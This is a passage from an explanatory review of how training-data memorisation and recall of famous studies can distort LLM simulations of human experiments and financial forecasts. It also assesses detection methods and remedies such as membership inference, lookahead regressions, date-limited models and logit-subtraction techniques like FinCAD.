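When gpt-oss-120B had no persona, naming the experiment raised its conformity from 0 to 83.3 per cent. In some responses it gave the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group, which looks more like acting out the experiment than yielding to pressure. The model may have recognised the experiment, but it could also have taken the word "conformity" as an instruction, since the prompt described the task as a replication of the "Asch conformity experiment". Bose proposes giving the task a false label, such as the name of an experiment on another subject, but has not yet done so.

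With the agreeable persona, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 per cent of trials with lines but only 3.8 per cent of trials with symbols, as one would expect if the effect depended on recall of Asch's experiment. The human figure was 37 per cent, so a researcher who tested only lines might have reported a successful replication. The two tasks were not equally hard, and the Llama models made errors in up to 10 per cent of symbol trials even without a group. But a harder task would normally increase conformity, so difficulty does not easily explain the fall.

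gpt-oss-120B dropped only from 96.7 to 85.8 per cent under the same conditions, and Bose suggests that a more general mechanism is at work. That mechanism may be no more than obedience to the prompt, which tells the model that it values group harmony. Without the persona, new content cut its conformity by more than half, from 83.3 to 39.2 per cent. The last figure happens to be very close to the human one, although the model never conformed at all when the prompt left out the name.

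Bose ran the remaining experiments only on gpt-oss-120B. The table gives three of them without a persona, on scales where 0 means no effect.

| Effect | People | Unnamed, textbook | Unnamed, new | Named, textbook | Named, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

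Framing is the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. In the textbook scenario, a disease threatens a population, and people prefer a programme with a certain result when they read how many it will save, but a gamble when they read how many will die. Bose measures the effect as the probability of choosing the certain option in the gain version minus the probability in the loss version. With the experiment named, these probabilities were 0.994 and 0.375 for the textbook scenario, a difference of 0.62.

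For an invented scenario about a logistics failure, the difference was 0.79. A model repeating the textbook figure should have shown the strongest effect in the textbook scenario, so the increase is evidence against gist recall of that figure. It is not evidence against script knowledge, which a model can apply in any setting, perhaps more freely when no remembered number constrains it. Each version used only one scenario, so the increase could also reflect some peculiarity of the logistics story.

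Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, shows how new content can create an effect. When the model knew the answer to a general-knowledge question, the number in the prompt had no influence. When Bose asked about invented commodities, the model returned the number. The anchor was the only information it had, so using it was arguably sensible. This difference has nothing to do with recall of anchoring experiments. People with partial knowledge fall somewhere in between.

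The sunk-cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, never exceeded 0.02 under any persona. Although it is one of the best-known findings about decisions, naming it did not produce it, so script knowledge does not always determine the response. However, the prompt stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which left little room for the effect.

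In the fifth experiment, the model was asked to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, a classic test of favouritism, and it often refused. Without a persona, naming the study raised refusals from 14.4 to 23.8 per cent for the textbook groups but lowered them from 19.4 to 10.0 per cent for groups assigned by a coin toss. Comparing favouritism between the two versions therefore leaves out a different share of responses from each. Rebuilding a scenario can change which questions a model answers as well as how it answers them.

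### Giving people the new version too

Bose took the human figures from studies of the original tasks, so it is not known how people would respond to the invented ones. This is a common gap. When a model's answer changes in a new scenario, it may have lost access to stored material, or it may be responding to the new content as people would. The obvious check is to give both versions to people and subtract:

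$$\text{unexplained change} = (M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{old}}) - (P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}),$$

where $M$ is the model's result and $P$ is the human one. Suppose a model accepts a fifth of the money in 50 per cent of runs with the original ultimatum game and 70 per cent with the flooded field. If people's acceptance rises from 45 to 66 per cent, the unexplained change is $20 - 21 = -1$ point, and there is no sign of lost recall. If people stay at 45 per cent, all 20 points need another explanation.

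Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, did this for judgements about broken rules, which can depend on a rule's text or on its purpose. If a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance, a blind customer with a quiet guide dog violates the text but not the purpose, and a customer with a naughty monkey does the reverse. Because the published scenarios had been online before the models' training cutoffs, the researchers wrote a matching set with new wording and characters, such as a squawking parrot in place of the monkey. They gave one set or the other to 115 people and to repeated runs of Llama 3.2 90B, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o.

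The researchers had predicted that the two sets would produce the same results, but they did not. Among people, breaking the text of a rule raised the rating of whether someone had broken the rule by 3.08 points on a seven-point scale in the old scenarios and by 2.78 in the new ones. All four models also gave less weight to the text in the new scenarios. Something in the new scenarios therefore had the same effect on people and models, though the researchers could not say what it was. Without the human sample, the models' drop could easily have been attributed to memorisation, because it appeared when the material was unfamiliar.

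Nunes and colleagues conclude that memorised responses to particular scenarios cannot explain the match between models and people. That seems right, with two reservations. First, the shift was small in people and large in the models, so the human change accounts for only part of the models' shift. Second, the new scenarios stayed close to the old ones. "No Dogs Permitted" became "Dogs are forbidden", and one of the four rules in both sets bans vehicles from a park, an example that legal philosophers have argued about since the 1950s. The new set is therefore a good test of verbatim recall but a weaker test of gist recall, and it doesn't test for script knowledge.

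A later part of the study used newer, smaller models and varied the instructions and the direction of the rating scale. The models' ratings correlated with people's at a median of about 0.91 and never below 0.77. The correlation was higher for the new scenarios than for the old ones, whereas memorised human answers would produce the opposite. However, the new scenarios were also online by then.

The researchers also included time limits in the prompts, although these cannot affect a model in the way they affect people. People give more weight to a rule's purpose when they have to answer within four seconds, and more to its text when they have to wait 15 seconds. A model that outputs a single digit takes the same time whatever deadline the prompt gives. The supposed time limit did not change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. In the newer group, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed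 their answers in the same direction as people, which Nunes and colleagues regard as a possible sign of memorisation. But a model could also produce this change from general knowledge of how people decide in a hurry, and a researcher simulating hurried people would want it to.

Nobody can run a human comparison for the July Crisis, and a comparison for the new variants that Aher and colleagues wrote for their early simulations would have required new participants.

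### When only the wording matters

Models can also respond to changes that don't affect the content. Bin Tareaf distinguished changes to the form of the information given to agents from changes to the information itself. Changes of form had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of information in 56 of 111. A few changes of form had large effects, however. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Describing each agent in a table instead of a sentence stopped groups of Phi-3 agents from agreeing on a name in the naming game, which they had done in 90 per cent of runs with the sentence.

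If cooperation falls by 58 points after a famous game is rewritten with its options in a new order, the cause could be recall or a preference for whichever option comes first. Recall would explain the fall if textbooks usually list cooperation first, because the new order would no longer match them. A preference for the first option might also appear in a game that nobody has written about.

Bin Tareaf nearly made such a mistake with the naming game, at first taking the models' quick agreement for retrieval of a known result. Six models agreed on a name as early as the test could detect. In the five whose records survived, each of the first 20 pairs matched on the first name in the list. However, all the agents had seen the ten names in the same order. When each agent received its own shuffled list, the five groups needed 75 to 129 interactions to agree, instead of 50. They still settled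 on the same name, so the models did share a preference for it, but the common order had hidden the negotiation between agents.

Translation is an extreme form of rewording. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran the same games in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, with native speakers correcting the translations, and found that the outcomes depended on the language. Huynh and colleagues found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. This could be because a Vietnamese prompt, for example, resembles the English research literature less, or because the model has learned different behaviour from Vietnamese text.

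Testing several paraphrases of each version helps to separate a real difference between the versions from one caused by a particular choice of words. The table gives invented percentages of runs in which a model refuses an offer of a fifth of the money, for five wordings of the original ultimatum game and five of the magazine story.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
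| Original game | 62 | 71 | 58 | 75 | 69 | 67 |
| Magazine story | 55 | 48 | 66 | 51 | 60 | 56 |

A researcher with only the second wording of each would report that the new story lowered refusals by 23 points, and one with only the third would report a rise of 8. The averages differ by 11 points. To judge whether this could be chance, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations across wordings, here 6.9 and 7.2, and let $m$ be the number of wordings per version. The standard error of the difference is

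$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{m}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between versions is about 10 points with one wording per version, so a difference of 11 points would mean little. With five wordings per version, the standard error is about 4.4 points, and the same difference is 2.5 times that. Running a single wording thousands of times would not help, because it would only measure the effect of that wording more precisely.

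The choice of wording can change a study's conclusions. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models. For most of the biases, wording caused more uncertainty than random variation did. Many effects that were significant when Pagliaro counted individual trials lost significance when the analysis compared different wordings.

Averaging over paraphrases reduces the effects of wording that varies between them, but not the effects of changes they all share. If the co-author always sounds like a friend, all five versions of the magazine story may make refusal less likely for a reason unrelated to recall. A human sample can reveal this. A cheaper check is to reword an obscure game to the same extent. If its results change as much as those of the ultimatum game, the model is probably sensitive to wording in general, and the change in the ultimatum game is weak evidence that rewording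 stopped the model from using memorised material.

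## Testing for memorisation, and remedies other than rewording

Rewording can change a model's answers for reasons other than lost recall. Researchers who can see the probability a model gives to each token can test for memorisation more directly, though some of these tests have proved less reliable than they first seemed.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests for a particular text in the training data by checking whether the model finds it more probable than comparable unseen text. The simplest score is the average loss of a text $x$ with $n$ tokens:

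$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is about 0.14. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, it is about 1.07, which suggests the model has not seen the text. But a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict, so some researchers divide the loss by a second model's loss on the same text. Others use Min-K% Prob, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, usually the lowest fifth. These are often details such as exact prices, which a model can seldom guess.

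In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried five such scores on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their 42,800 short prompts, such as "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at", covered 50 large American companies. They counted a prompt as seen if its date fell before the model's training cutoff. A composite score separated seen from unseen prompts perfectly, but only because it included the time between the date and the cutoff, which also defined "seen".

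They then held the date fixed and tried to identify which of the seven models had that date in their training period. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen case looks more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one, where guessing scores 0.5. The plain loss reached an AUC of 0.99. However, the newer models, which have later cutoffs, give almost any text a lower loss. When Roy and colleagues adjusted the scores for each model's usual level, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54.

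That adjustment would also have hidden much of any real effect. About 92 per cent of the prompts predate the Qwen models' training cutoff and only 14 per cent predate that of the GPT-2 models, so each model's usual level already includes most of whatever effect training had on that model. A difference of one standard deviation between seen and unseen prompts would shrink to about a fifth of a standard deviation between Qwen and GPT-2.

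A check on a single model, TinyLlama, is more convincing. Across all dates, the model's scores separated seen from unseen prompts with an AUC of 0.93, but this fell to 0.38 for dates within three months of its cutoff. A slow drift in the scores over time would explain both figures. If the scores reflected memorisation, they should still have separated the prompts near the cutoff, although a training corpus probably contains few accounts of the last months it covers.

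Roy and colleagues wrote these prompts from templates, so the prompts may never have appeared in a training corpus. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) avoided this problem in *Reading or Remembering?* by using OLMo 2, whose training corpus anyone can search. They searched it for distinctive 14-word passages from the published statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Min-K% Prob distinguished statements from minutes well (0.83). Among documents of the same type and year, it barely distinguished those they found in the corpus from those they did not (0.54, which could be chance).

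Roy and colleagues hoped to improve a trading strategy by filtering out contaminated forecasts. The first version of their paper reported a large gain. They have withdrawn that result, partly because they had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own. In the corrected results, dropping the weakest model did slightly better than any filter.

### Measuring recall of the outcome

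A model may recall what happened without having stored any particular report of it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, therefore test for the outcome directly. They give Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may also answer "unknown". They add the probabilities of the two definite answers and call the sum lookahead propensity:

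$$\text{LAP} = P_{\text{up}} + P_{\text{down}}.$$

In July 2020 Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares soared the next day. Given only the company and that date, the model assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

In a separate prompt, the model reads a headline and forecasts whether it is good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Gao and colleagues then fit a regression of the next day's return $r$ on the forecast $F$, the propensity, and the product of the two:

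$$r = \varphi F + \eta\,\text{LAP} + \delta\,(F \times \text{LAP}) + \text{other terms}.$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the forecasts predict returns better on days for which the model has more recall, as one would expect if recall leaks into the forecasts.

Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, a one-step better forecast went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher with no recall ($\varphi$) and 0.303 points higher with full recall, a difference of 0.162 ($\delta$). A similar test on companies' investment spending also gave a positive $\delta$, but it was barely significant. The recalled direction predicted returns even without a headline, but only in the half of the data with higher LAP, so at least some of the recall was accurate.

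The regression is weaker evidence that the model used this recall. LAP was highest in 2020, when share prices swung sharply, and on such days a correct reading of the news goes with larger returns whether or not the model remembers them. Gao and colleagues point out that $\delta$ was no longer significant for headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff, but LAP was almost exactly zero throughout that year, so there was too little variation in it to estimate $\delta$ reliably. The forecasts also predicted returns about twice as strongly in 2024 as before, so other differences between the periods had a larger effect than any help from memory.

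A definite answer to a date-only question can also be a lucky guess. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether the American economy had grown at an annual rate of more than 2 per cent in a given quarter. One model whose training data ended in 2011 scored an AUC of 0.60 on later quarters, where chance is 0.50, apparently because its habitual answers happened to suit the period. The researchers recommend comparing a model with others whose training data ended before the outcome, instead of with chance. By that standard, six of seven modern models had memorised something about past growth. It was unclear whether this improved their economic forecasts, because the differences in error were a few per cent and the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9 per cent or more.

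### An instruction to ignore later knowledge

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only what people knew on a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with more than 400 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models had probably seen the answers to the older questions in training, while the newer questions were settled after every model's cutoff. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and a constant answer of 0.5 scores 0.25.

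The models were told to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction worked, they should have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48 per cent of the gap. It closed 91 per cent for business questions and 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, presumably because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

Part of the remaining gap may exist because the older questions were easier, not because the model had memorised the answers. The older questions were settled by early 2024 and the newer ones in 2025 or later, so someone who knew nothing after January 2023 would probably also have found the older ones easier. Li and colleagues have better evidence of memorisation from questions settled in late 2024, before DeepSeek V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. On these, DeepSeek's error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions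 settled after both cutoffs.

Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem. With the instruction, more than 98 per cent of the reasoning did not refer to later events, yet the gap persisted. The gap was larger in models specially trained to reason (0.086) than in the others (0.064).

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) separates direct questions about later facts from questions that later events affect only indirectly. According to *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), which builds on that work, the instruction is fairly effective for direct questions but much less so for indirect ones. Simulations depend mostly on the indirect kind. For example, a model playing the government in Vienna in July 1914 may correctly deny any knowledge of a world war, yet still use that knowledge when choosing its moves.

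### Scenarios dated after the training cutoff

Testing on events from after the training cutoff, as with the unpublished survey experiments, works with any model if it cannot search the web and its developer has stated the cutoff correctly.

Stated cutoffs can be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues found central-bank documents in OLMo 2's corpus only up to November 2022, a year before the official cutoff. A corpus that ends earlier than stated is harmless, but one that runs later would invalidate the test.

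The main drawback of using events from after the training cutoff is that there are fewer of them. Gao and colleagues had 91,357 headlines from before the cutoff and 7,568 from the year after it. A comparison of several models can use only events that postdate all of their cutoffs, and each new model moves the earliest usable date forward. A new scenario also doesn't remove a model's script knowledge.

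### Models trained only on earlier text

Another approach is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. ChronoGPT is a series of such models, with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Each version starts from the previous year's model and continues training on the new year's text (*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, 2025). In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) then trained the models to follow instructions. Ordinary instruction-training examples contain a lot of recent knowledge, so the researchers screened them with GPT-4.1 and kept only those that, according to GPT-4.1, someone could certainly have written before 2000.

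To check whether later data had leaked into training, He and colleagues gave each model a list of American presidents and asked for the next name. The models got 67 of 83 right for elections up to their cutoffs and none right for later ones. A few of the errors were basic, such as a model with a 2016 cutoff naming Martin Luther King, so some failures to name future presidents may reflect the models' limited ability as well as their lack of later data.

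That weakness results from the method. ChronoGPT's base models were trained on about 70 billion tokens, while Qwen 1.5 1.8B, a small model by current standards, was trained on about 31 times as many. When an automatic judge compared their answers to general instructions, it preferred ChronoGPT's in only 13 to 17 per cent of cases.

He and colleagues also used the models to trade shares on news. ChronoGPT's risk-adjusted return was at least 54 per cent of the conventional models', which they take as a lower limit on how much predictive power survives without hindsight. The conventional models' advantage could come from hindsight or greater ability. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens for each cutoff year. Each model gets steadily worse at predicting text from further past its cutoff, as it should if its training data contains no later text.

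Because these models are weak, they may be more useful as a comparison than as a replacement. Arunkumar and colleagues use them this way, to find out how well a model can do on a question without having memorised the answer.

### Subtracting hindsight from the probabilities

A researcher can also leave a capable model as it is and correct its output. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. Raising or lowering a token's logit makes that token more or less probable.

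Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust these scores with the help of two small models. They train one on material the large model should forget and the other on material it should keep. At each token, they add the difference between the small models to the large model's logits:

$$\ell_{\text{adjusted}} = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{keep}} - \ell_{\text{forget}}).$$

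If the "forget" model gives a token a higher probability than the "keep" model does, the correction lowers that token's score. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The table shows an example of a choice between two tokens, with invented logits.

| | "war" | "talks" | Probability of "war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 3 | 1 | 88% |
| "Forget" model | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| "Keep" model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
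| Adjusted, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Adjusted, $\alpha = 2$ | 0 | 2 | 12% |

If $\alpha$ is too large, the simulated government avoids war because war is the remembered answer, so memory still determines the result. Another version of the method forbids the tokens on which the two small models differ most.

Merchant and Levy tested both versions on company mergers, using Gemma 3 27B as the large model and Gemma 3 4B for the small ones. They chose 41 deals that the large model could recall and the small one mostly could not. They told the large model that it was the end of the year before a deal and asked which companies the buyer might consider. Both versions significantly reduced how often the model named the real target. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.9 to 77.6 per cent with the subtraction and to 75.1 per cent with the ban.

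Running two 4-billion-parameter models beside one of 27 billion adds about 30 per cent to the computation. The method is also sensitive to format, because the subtraction gives wrong results if the small models predict a different start to a list from the large one. The "forget" model was trained on questions and answers about the same deals that were in the test, so the experiment shows that the method can suppress a known list of facts, which is easier than suppressing everything after a date.

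### FinCAD

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes FinCAD, which runs the same model with two prompts and subtracts one set of logits from the other. It therefore needs no extra models.

The procedure first searches for an instruction that brings out what the model remembers. A program tries different instructions on up to 200 past share-price movements and keeps the one that yields the most correct answers from only a company's name and a date. For three of the five models in the main tests, the program kept its starting instruction, which asks the model to recall what it knows from its training data.

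Next, FinCAD estimates how much the model remembers about a company $s$ on a date $t$. It has the model complete a sentence about whether the share went up or down, and computes the uncertainty $H$, which is 0 if the model is sure of one answer and 1 if both are equally probable. It compares this with the average $\bar H_s$ for the same company over twelve other dates, and with $\sigma_s$, the variation between those dates. Leaving aside a cap, the strength of the correction is

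$$\alpha(s,t) = \alpha_{\max} \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}\right) \times \max\!\left(0, \frac{\bar H_s - H(s,t)}{\Delta}\right),$$

where $\alpha_{\max}$, $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta$ are fixed settings for each model. The correction is strong when the model is unusually sure about this particular date. It is weak when the model is equally sure about every date, because that suggests a general opinion of the company.

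Finally, the model generates its trading decision. At every token, FinCAD combines the logits from the full prompt, which contains the financial data, with those from the memory prompt, which does not:

$$\ell_{\text{adjusted}} = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{memory}}.$$

Li, Wang and Ma had five models trade the shares of five large technology companies. For Qwen2.5-14B, FinCAD lowered the final portfolio value for 2010 to 2020 by 45 per cent on average, but changed it by less than 2 per cent for 2025, which is after the cutoff. Lower profits alone do not show that FinCAD removed hindsight, since any disturbance might lower them. Even without FinCAD, Qwen earned less on each of the five shares than an investor who bought and held them, so it made no exceptional profit that could be attributed to hindsight. With Llama 3.1 8B, FinCAD raised average returns. The small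 effect in 2025 is partly a result of how FinCAD was calibrated, because the researchers set $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$ from the models' uncertainty after the cutoff.

The comparison with other remedies uses eleven models trading a fund that tracks the American stock market. If performance on past data reflects skill, the models that did best in 2010–2020 should also do best in 2025. The table shows the average correlation between the models' rankings in the two periods.

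| Treatment of the 2010–2020 test | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.779 |
| Pseudonyms | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later events | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

FinCAD did best, but its improvement over the standard prompt disappears without one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The averages cover 330 overlapping groups drawn from the same eleven models, and all of them rest on one later year. The test also put the other remedies at a disadvantage. The pseudonyms replaced the fund's name but kept the dates, which are enough to identify what the whole market did. The standard prompt already told the models not to use later knowledge, so the comparison shows only that a more forceful instruction did worse than a brief one.

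FinCAD changed four models' average accuracy on five general benchmarks by between −1.7 and +2.2 points. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, lost 4.3 points on average and 21.3 on school mathematics. Nobody has yet tested FinCAD on models with more than 14 billion parameters.

### Use with simulated people

Most of these methods come from finance, where every forecast has a date and market results soon show whether it was right. The responses of a simulated participant in Milgram's experiment have no such date or later result to check them against. Some methods may also be unusable on commercial models because they need access that those models don't provide.

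| Method | Access it needs | Fit with simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Probabilities of the tokens in the prompt | Poor, because it tests for a text and not for a finding |
| Look-ahead regression | Probabilities of the answers | Only for large collections of experiments with known results |
| Instruction to ignore | None | Easy to use, but incomplete |
| Scenarios after the cutoff | None | Good, if someone collects new human data |
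| Date-limited models | A suitable model | Useful as a comparison for recent findings |
| Merchant and Levy's subtraction | Logits, and training of small models | Possible in principle |
| FinCAD | Logits | Its rule for setting the strength does not carry over |

Testing on new experiments carries over best to simulations of people. The drawback of telling a model to ignore a study is that the prompt usually has to name it, and some of the effects in Bose's experiments appeared only when the prompt named the study. Date-limited models may have cutoffs too late to exclude older studies. The training data for the earliest ChronoGPT ends in 1999, decades after the Asch and Milgram experiments, so every version's training data may include accounts of both.

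Merchant and Levy's subtraction needs a collection of texts to forget but doesn't need dated outcomes, so a researcher could build the collection from accounts of the ultimatum game. Choosing the texts to keep would be harder, because people do refuse unfair offers, and a model that has never read about the game should still predict this from ordinary accounts of quarrels over money. If the "keep" texts contain too few such accounts, the subtraction will remove the general pattern along with the published result, and the simulated players will accept offers that real people would refuse.
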